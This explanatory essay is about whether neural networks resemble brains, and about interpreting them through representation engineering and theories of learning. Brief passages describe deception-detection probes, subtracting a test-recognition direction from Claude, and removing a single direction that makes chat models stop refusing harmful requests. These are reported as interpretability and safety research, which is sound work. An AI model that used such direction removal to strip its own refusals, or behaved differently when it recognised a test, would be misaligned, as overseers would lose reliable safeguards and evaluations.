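Supporters of the brain view can say that we should expect slow progress in understanding language models, because trained networks resemble brains and nobody fully understands a brain either. This argument works only if the resemblance is real and of a kind that makes a system hard to understand. Neuroscientists have spent more than a decade measuring it, and the results look impressive but are hard to interpret.

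### Two ways to measure likeness

The usual method is to try to predict brain recordings from a network. Researchers present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to an animal or person. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that matches the response at one place in the brain:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

Researchers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and so on using some of the pictures, and test the prediction on the rest. Brain recordings are noisy, so the researchers also estimate the best score any model could reach, for example from how well a brain's response to a picture predicts its response to the same picture later. If that limit is a correlation of 0.5 and the network reaches 0.4, the network has achieved 80 per cent of the best possible score.

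Representational similarity analysis compares which inputs produce similar activity in a network and in a brain. Researchers measure how much the network's activations differ between each pair of pictures, do the same for the brain's responses, and correlate the two lists of differences.

The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose the comparing network for two switches is a brain, and the counting network is a scientist's model of it. The table gives the distance between the activations of the two middle units for different pairs of settings.

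| Pair of settings | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|
| Both off, and both on | 2.24 | 0 |
| Only the first on, and only the second on | 0 | 1.41 |
| Both off, and one on | 1 | 1 |
| One on, and both on | 1.41 | 1 |

Across all six pairs of settings, the correlation between the two networks is about −0.89, so they look like near opposites in a similarity analysis. But if an instrument records only the total activity of the brain's two units, g₁ + g₂, the model predicts the recording perfectly, because h₁ − 2h₂ always equals that total. If the instrument records g₁ alone, the model's best prediction accounts for a third of the variation. Brain scanners measure something like the total, since each point in a typical scan reflects the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells. A model can therefore predict such data perfectly while using a different algorithm from the brain's.

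### High scores in vision and language

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway that helps them recognise objects. Their best network had learned to categorise objects and had never been fitted to brain data, yet its last layer accounted for just under half of the variation in the cells' responses that any model could explain. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict these responses better.

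The best-known result for language came in 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. They compared the models' scores with a limit based on how well other people's recordings predicted each person's. On one set of brain scans, the best models reached nearly 100 per cent of this limit, but the limit was a correlation of only 0.32, which amounts to about 10 per cent of the variation in the scans. The rest is noise, or activity that differs from person to person.

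Models have not kept becoming more like the brain as they have become more capable. In 2025, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf reported results from more than 600 vision models they had trained under controlled conditions. Larger models behaved more like primates, but their match with brain recordings levelled off as size increased. The same year, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas tracked knowledge of grammar more closely than reasoning or knowledge of the world. Reasoning and knowledge of the world are the abilities people most want to explain in a large model, and even a good match with the language areas is little help in explaining them.

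### What can produce a high score

In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. In the main data set, people read short passages one sentence at a time, and earlier researchers had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing. Brain scans change slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar scans regardless of their meaning. Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature recording only which sentences were close together in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

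The researchers then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. Language models with random weights, which had scored surprisingly well in earlier work, now explained no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. Length, position and the meanings of individual words also accounted for most of what the trained models explained. The trained models still resembled the brain somewhat, but much less than the headline score suggests.

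Very different networks also get similar scores, so a high score can't show which design the brain shares. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with human brain scans. Models with different architectures and training tasks predicted the scans almost equally well, and the choice of training pictures made more difference.

In 2023, Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung tested whether the usual scores for comparing artificial networks with brains can identify a network's design. As in the experiment on the video-game chip, they used a system whose design was already known, replacing the brain recordings with activations from an artificial network. The scores' success varied a good deal and depended on factors unrelated to the design, such as which pictures the researchers used.

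Comparisons of a model's representations with human judgements have the same weakness. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that the result can change with the layer a researcher chooses, how the model divides text into pieces, and the measure of distance. They conclude that similarity depends on both the model and the assumptions used to compare it with people.

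Two large models published in 2025 show that a model can predict brain activity or behavior well without explaining it. One predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice, even for animals and kinds of picture absent from its training data. The other, Centaur, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, grant that the mouse model's weights contain information about cell types and connections, but find that the model does not reveal how the cortex computes. Centaur sometimes predicts well even without a description of the task, by relying on patterns in earlier choices. Serre and Pavlick warn that neuroscientists may replace one black box with another of similar complexity.

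*Trading places*, in The Transmitter, suggests that neuroscience and AI research have partly exchanged roles. Some neuroscientists now build large predictive models, while mechanistic interpretability researchers try to draw a kind of wiring map of artificial networks.

### Mechanisms that appear in both

Particular mechanisms are better evidence of similarity than an overall score, because researchers can examine what each part does. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at one angle. Image networks nearly always learn similar detectors in their first layer. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested a reason, using a program that learned to describe patches of natural photographs with only a few active elements at a time. Most of its elements came to resemble Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Edges describe photographs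 efficiently, so very different systems can arrive at them independently.

The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in an image network also have rough counterparts in the monkey brain. In the late 1990s, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor found cells in a middle stage of the visual pathway that respond to curved parts of an outline.

Some units in CLIP, an image model, resemble the human brain cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a unit that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Olah writes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that he used to think the comparison with brains was superficial, but changed his mind because his team kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

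Olah compares the similarities between brains and artificial networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same ability, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins. He cautions that the usual examples concern what animals can do, whereas features are internal parts. Two systems can easily share an ability without sharing the parts that produce it. There is also some risk of selection bias, because people who know the neuroscience will notice the units that match it and may have no name for the others.

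Grid cells are the most disputed example. These cells help animals keep track of where they are, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction, and some of its units developed similar patterns. This seemed to show that the task itself produces grid cells.

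Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that conclusion in 2022 after training thousands of networks. Most learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on choices such as how the researchers encoded the position the network had to report. The encoding that worked used artificial cells that were active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, a pattern Schaeffer and colleagues considered unrealistic. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the units appear exactly when their earlier mathematical theory predicts. Even if they are right, the task alone isn't enough to produce grid-like units, and a researcher who already knows about grid cells can choose settings that do.

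Most of these shared mechanisms are also among the easiest parts of either system to explain. An edge detector, for example, is much more like a named variable in a program than a set of interactions that are hard to trace. So the best evidence that networks resemble brains comes from parts that also fit the view of networks as programs quite well.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a resemblance on a larger scale. They started from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where any of these processes can use it and the person can report it.

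Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model could put into words if asked. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations at one word would change the final layer at that word and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

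Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the model's output weights, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Effects are averaged over many texts because the aim is to find the words that the model is generally disposed to output. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every text has an average effect of 2. One that raises it by 20 in one text out of 1,000, and has no effect in the others, has an average effect of only 0.02.

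Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction. "J-space" is the set of activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce in combination. J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in any layer.

They then tested whether the model reasons with these directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space of its middle layers although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials.

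To check whether the J-space matters more than other directions, the researchers used a separate method to find the model's representation of intermediate ideas, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The J-space part made up roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from later reaching the J-space.

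Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The character counts that help the model break lines also stay out of the J-space until the model is asked for them. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers, two-step reasoning almost disappeared, but multiple-choice scores hardly changed.

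### How far the workspace resembles a brain's

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they don't claim to have found the brain's whole architecture in it. They found no clearly separate specialist processes feeding the workspace, and information spreads during one pass through the layers instead of circulating in loops. They don't know how information gets into the J-space and can't reliably predict which tasks will need it.

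The method is also limited to ideas that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to people. In a broader test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. They selected the directions for their effect on the model's output, so the link with verbal report is partly a result of that choice, and the main discovery is the link with silent reasoning.

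Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), which Anthropic invited and published as part of *External commentary*. They call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly or not at all, which they call ignition. Later tests on Claude found something similar. When researchers blended the representations of two countries, the early layers reflected the mixture and the middle layers settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated in Claude.

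The commentators also note that people can usually hold only three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space can hold about 25 words, though these seem to express around six coherent ideas. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace cells with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Their exchanges with Anthropic led to new experiments, so their commentary is expert but not an independent replication.

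The model's brain-like organisation made part of it easier to understand. Researchers could find an intermediate idea, name it, replace it and predict the new answer, much as a programmer might change a variable while a program runs. But over 90 per cent of the variation lies outside the J-space, which is where the fluent Spanish came from. The result fits the biological position best, because the readable structure is inside a much larger system that remains mostly unexplained.

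### Differences in access

Brains and networks differ in several ways that affect how well anyone can study them.

| | Living brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small share of the cells, with noise | Every activation, exactly |
| Connections | Complete maps for a few small animals, without most strengths | Every weight |
| Repeated tests | A brain that changes between trials | The same network each time |
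| Learning | From seconds to a lifetime | Usually none after training ends |
| Flow of activity | Loops that can sustain themselves | One pass through the layers for each word, with the output returning as input |
| Recent past | Memories that fade | Earlier activations that stay available |
| Position of a function | Similar across individuals | Arbitrary within a layer |

Most of these differences favour the person studying the network. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists his advantages over neuroscientists and argues that his field should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Besides recording every unit's activity and reading every weight, he can start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it excites a chosen unit as much as possible. If the result is a whole dog's head rather than just an ear, the unit probably responds to the whole head. Without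 this technique, it is hard to distinguish what a unit detects from things that often appear in the same photographs.

Many image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. A small team can examine all of the network's units. Researchers can also study the same copy of a network and build on each other's findings, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it. This advantage of sharing is weaker for commercial models, whose weights are usually secret. Outsiders can apply Gurnee's method to open models but can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

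Differences in learning and memory make language models easier to study than brains in some ways and harder in others. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that brains learn on many time scales, while a language model has a long period of training and then runs with fixed weights. Fixed weights make experiments much cleaner. But a language model can draw on activations from anywhere earlier in a long text, so an investigator may have to trace an answer back through thousands of words.

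### Where brains may be easier to study

Brains have an advantage that Olah doesn't list, which is that some functions are in similar places in different people. The region that first processes vision is at the back of the head in nearly everyone, and a patch that responds strongly to faces is in roughly the same place in most people. Genes guide much of the brain's long-range wiring before birth. Related functions also tend to be close together, because long connections take a lot of energy to grow and maintain.

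A crude instrument can reveal something useful about a brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains. Olds and Milner had no wiring map and could not record single cells during the experiment, but they had found places connected with reward, which other researchers could look for in other animals.

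Position matters much less in an artificial network. If h₁ and h₂ in the counting network swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and ordinary training does not favor any of them. Finding a unit for faces in one network therefore doesn't help a researcher locate one in another.

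Networks have some large-scale order. Representations in early layers stay close to the input and those in late layers to the output, and the J-space carries useful content only from about a third of the way through the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas to 18 language models. It identified units that mattered far more for language than randomly chosen ones did. They found similar groups of units for reasoning and social understanding in only some of the models.

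Knowing where the brain carries out a function is only the start of explaining it. Olds and Milner found where to stimulate a rat's brain to reward it, but not how the brain works out what is rewarding. The brain's modules help researchers divide up the problem, which Simon thought made complex systems manageable, but each module still contains millions of cells that respond to mixtures of things.

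### What follows from likeness

A network that resembles a brain may still be understandable. Neuroscientists struggle to understand brains partly because of how brains are organised and partly because they can't measure enough, and only the first problem applies to networks. A network can also be hard to understand without resembling a brain. For example, nobody has explained the ARC network with 432 weights, which is nothing like a brain.

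Suppose engineers could copy a human brain into a computer, cell by cell. The copy would be as much like a brain as any network could be, but researchers could record all of it, rerun the same moment many times and change one connection at a time. They would probably learn more from it in a few years than they could from the original. They would still have to work out what its cells were doing, and the experiment on the video-game chip suggests that perfect records would not be enough for that.

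## Explaining networks by their representations or their training instead of their circuits

Critics of mechanistic interpretability recommend looking for patterns across all of an artificial network's neurons or studying how the network learned what it knows. Researchers with a perfect copy of a brain could use the same two approaches instead of starting with individual cells.

### Finding a direction by contrast

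Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the first approach in *Representation Engineering*. They modelled it on the kind of neuroscience that Barack and Krakauer call Hopfieldian, which follows the state of a whole population of cells. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers first read a model by finding the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, then control the model by changing that pattern.

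To find a pattern for honesty, Zou and colleagues run a chat model on the same replies under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They subtract one set of activations from the other, which cancels most of the information about the text and leaves mainly the effect of the instruction. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This method measures variation around the average, so it would miss a difference that every pair shares. To avoid this, they reverse the sign of every other difference, so that the differences lie on both sides of zero. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

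Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations in four pairs differ by (4.1, 2.9), (3.9, 3.1), (4, 3) and (4, 3). The shared direction, scaled to a length of 1, is about v = (0.8, 0.6). If a new text produces the activations x = (2, 1), researchers can do three things with v:

- read the model: x · v = 2.2
- steer it towards honesty: x + 2v = (3.6, 2.2), which raises the reading to 4.2
- remove the pattern: x − 2.2v = (0.24, −0.32), which lowers the reading to 0

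This kind of steering makes the same change for every text. Zou and colleagues got stronger control by calculating a new difference for each input, but this requires running the model on extra prompts each time.

### How well reading and steering work

Zou and colleagues tested a direction for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers usually score a model on the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32 per cent by this method. When Zou and colleagues instead took the answer with the highest reading on the truthfulness direction, the average rose to between 57 and 61 per cent, depending on the examples they had used to find that direction.

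The researchers concluded that the models often knew the right answer but gave a false one. But a misconception can be the most probable continuation of a question simply because many people have written it down, so the usual score may be a poor measure of honesty. The researchers also asked the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, a method that averaged 47 per cent. For the medium-sized model, it did slightly better than one of the three versions of the direction.

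A high reading shows only that a direction correlates with a concept. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. They list three stronger tests: changing the pattern of activity and watching the behaviour, removing it and seeing what the model loses, and restoring it and seeing what returns.

Evaluations from 2025 found that reading works better than steering. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained detectors on the activations of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, partly with contrasting instructions like Zou's. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, their detector caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive ones. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a service that sends a million honest replies a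 day would get 10,000 false alarms.

The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. Subtracting average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept. For steering, however, putting the request in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the activations. Daniel Tan and colleagues had found in 2024 that the effect of a steering direction varies greatly from one input to another, and that on some inputs it is the opposite of what was intended.

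Steering is more useful where prompting doesn't work. A prompt can't reliably stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, but Anthropic's researchers could subtract the direction for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-space experiments likewise swapped ideas that a model had not put into words, though the swaps often failed.

Hendrycks, who was one of Zou's co-authors, and Hiscott cite more uses in their AI Frontiers essay, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attacks, but give no figures. They argue that researchers can set safety objectives and check a model's representations against them without first working out its mechanisms.

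### Steering without knowing the algorithm

The two small networks for the switch problem show that this approach can miss how a network computes its answer. In the counting network, the direction (1, −2) across the two middle units gives the answer exactly, and adding 0.2 times that direction raises the output by 1. In the comparing network, the direction (1, 1) also gives the answer exactly, and adding half of it raises the output by 1. An investigator could therefore read and steer both networks perfectly without learning that one counts and the other compares, and without being able to predict where their answers differ.

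More than one direction may control the same behavior. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction stopped a range of chat models from refusing harmful requests. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as regions spanned by more than one direction. The 2024 result was correct and useful, but it didn't fully explain how the models represent refusal, let alone how they decide when to refuse.

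The method also depends on someone thinking of the concept first. Researchers can write prompts that contrast honesty with dishonesty because they already know to look for them, but they can't do the same for a concept that has no human name or a danger nobody has imagined.

Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that circuits probably can't fully explain networks even in principle. Their main evidence is that networks survive the loss of whole layers. But the square-root program shows that a definite algorithm can survive such a loss too.

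### Explaining the recipe

The other approach explains the process that produced a network rather than the finished weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the papers on AlphaGo and on early image networks already do this. Those papers give the architecture, the loss function that scores errors, the learning rule and the source of the data.

A training recipe is also more useful than a finished network to anyone who wants to change what the network does. Someone who has only a network trained on photographs can do little with it beyond its existing task, but the recipe would let them train a new network on X-rays.

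Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a good enough language for describing a trained network would let people write a capable network directly, without training. Researchers have passed this demanding test on a tiny scale, by hand-writing curve detectors and, at ARC, a network that finds the second-largest number, but nobody can do it for recognising objects in general.

Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to brains. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put the number of adjustable synapses in the brain at over 100 trillion. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome could individually specify only about one synapse in 17,000. General genetic rules, chance or experience must determine most of the rest. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns before asking how it works.

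Knowing how a network will be trained isn't enough to predict which algorithm it will learn. Zhong and colleagues had to look inside their trained addition networks to find out whether each used the clock method or the pizza method.

### Fitting the world directly

Hasson and colleagues doubt that there is usually a simple rule to find. They think brains and artificial networks both use "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of connections until their responses match a huge number of examples.

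They illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the formula for a sine wave does, but it failed outside that range, where they tested it out to −15 and 15. They conclude that it had learned to fill the gaps between known points without learning the rule. They then trained a network of the same design on 30,000 points from an irregular curve, with x between −15 and 15. It fitted that curve too, although no simple formula describes it.

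If this is how networks succeed, the explanation lies largely in the data. Hasson and colleagues describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. With so many examples, nearly every new face lies between familiar ones. If the designers had left out all East Asian faces, the same network would recognise those faces badly. They also warn that someone who finds a sine wave inside the first network has mostly rediscovered what the experimenters put into its training data.

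Vision researchers have since used the idea. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports simulations in which direct fit appears to be a workable way to learn to see. It calls such models simple in concept but complex in that they have millions of parameters. The fitting process is indeed simple in concept, but that doesn't make the fitted model any less complex.

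Direct fit can still produce a rule. In the modular addition network, the inputs were arbitrary symbols, so no sum lay "between" two others until training placed the numbers on circles. The network then computed sums it had never seen by rotation, a definite algorithm.

Mechanisms can also explain failures that direct fit only describes. If the units in the sine network compute max(0, …), its output is made of a finite number of straight pieces. Beyond the last bend it continues in a straight line, so it can't keep following the wave. Gao and colleagues could also predict from their bracket circuit that long lists would cause errors, which is much more specific than a warning about inputs outside the training data.

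### What theories of learning have derived

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that training is becoming predictable. It proposes a "learning mechanics" that would describe averages over many weights, much as the gas laws describe averages over many molecules. So far, learning mechanics consists of simple cases that have been solved exactly, results for infinitely large networks, and regularities that researchers have measured but only partly explained.

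One solved case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear step. In the smallest example, an input x passes through two weights, a and b, to give the output abx, and the right answer is sx. Let u = ab be the strength of the relation that the network has learned so far. If a and b start out equal and training takes very small steps, then in suitable units of time

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

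Learning starts slowly because the change in each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It speeds up as they grow and stops when u reaches s.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a larger linear network splits into independent components, called modes, that each follow an equation of this kind. In data about living things, a strong mode might be the difference between animals and plants, because it affects many properties, while a weak mode might be the difference between two kinds of bird. The table shows a mode with s = 4 and another with s = 1, both starting at u = 0.001.

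| Time | Strong mode, share learned | Weak mode, share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the stronger relation almost completely before it makes much progress on the weaker one. Anyone who knows the data can predict this order without training the network.

The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs and a carefully chosen starting point, and a linear network can't solve even the two-switch problem. But ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the result seems to describe part of how they learn.

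The size of training steps also affects how sharply the error curves at the weights that training reaches. In the example of a single wrong weight, the squared error (2 + w)² has a curvature of 2, and each step of one tenth of the slope left 80 per cent of the distance to the right value. With steps of 1.1 times the slope, each step would overshoot the right value and land 20 per cent further from it than before. In general, training on a curve of this shape is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the step size. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the curvature tends to rise to about this limit and stay there. Theorists have worked out that it stops rising because the growing overshoots push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

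Theory also has practical uses. Rules derived by studying infinitely wide networks let engineers choose a step size on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one.

The theory has large gaps. A model's error falls along a smooth curve called a power law as its size, data and computing increase, but no theory can reliably predict how steeply. Theorists have solved some special nonlinear networks but have no general method for the rest. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also acknowledges that its approach, learning mechanics, is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. It expects learning mechanics to relate to interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology.

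### Whether learning is too complex to explain

Training may be hard to understand even though its code is short. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem. Researchers can see every step and still not understand why training went as it did.

They give three reasons. First, training is sensitive to the initial weights. In one experiment, a network learned with one method of choosing them but failed to learn with another that differed in a single number. Second, training contains feedback, because the change in each weight depends on all the other weights, and they depend on it. Third, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training picture altered a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures.

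Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since removing these properties would change how networks learn. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The two weights in the linear example feed back on each other, but the equation can still be solved exactly. Starting ten times closer to zero delays the weak mode by about 1.15 units of time but doesn't change what the network learns. This easy case doesn't prove that realistic training is tractable, but it shows that feedback and dependence on the starting point don't by themselves make a process inexplicable.

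Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser description might work where tracking every weight fails. Ecologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey even though they can't follow each hunt. Learning mechanics is an attempt to do the same for networks.

Their argument is also about training, not the finished network. Anatomists can explain how the heart works, although nobody could have predicted its evolution. If learning is opaque, that is a bigger problem for explaining networks by their training than for explaining them by taking the trained network apart.

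### Which kinds of understanding each could provide

Anyone with the weights already has a complete record of the network, which is the first of the five kinds of understanding. The two approaches differ in what they could add.

| Kind of understanding | Representation engineering | Theories of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without running the network | Very little, because a reading requires the activations on that input | Average error and order of learning in some cases, but not the answer to a particular question |
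| A short account | A short description of one pattern at a time | A short account of how the network learned, but not of what it learned |
| An answer to any particular question | Only for concepts that investigators can name and contrast | Mainly for questions about changes to the training |
| An account of every part | No | No, because it deliberately averages over the parts |

Neither approach could replace a complete explanation of a network in terms of its parts, but a theory of learning might show when to expect one. Circuit researchers assume that features are directions, that only a few matter for any given input, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* aims to derive the conditions under which training makes these assumptions true. Such a result would bear directly on whether ordinary training produces readable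 programs. It still wouldn't reveal what a particular model has learned about balloons, because that depends on facts in the training data that no general theory of learning contains.
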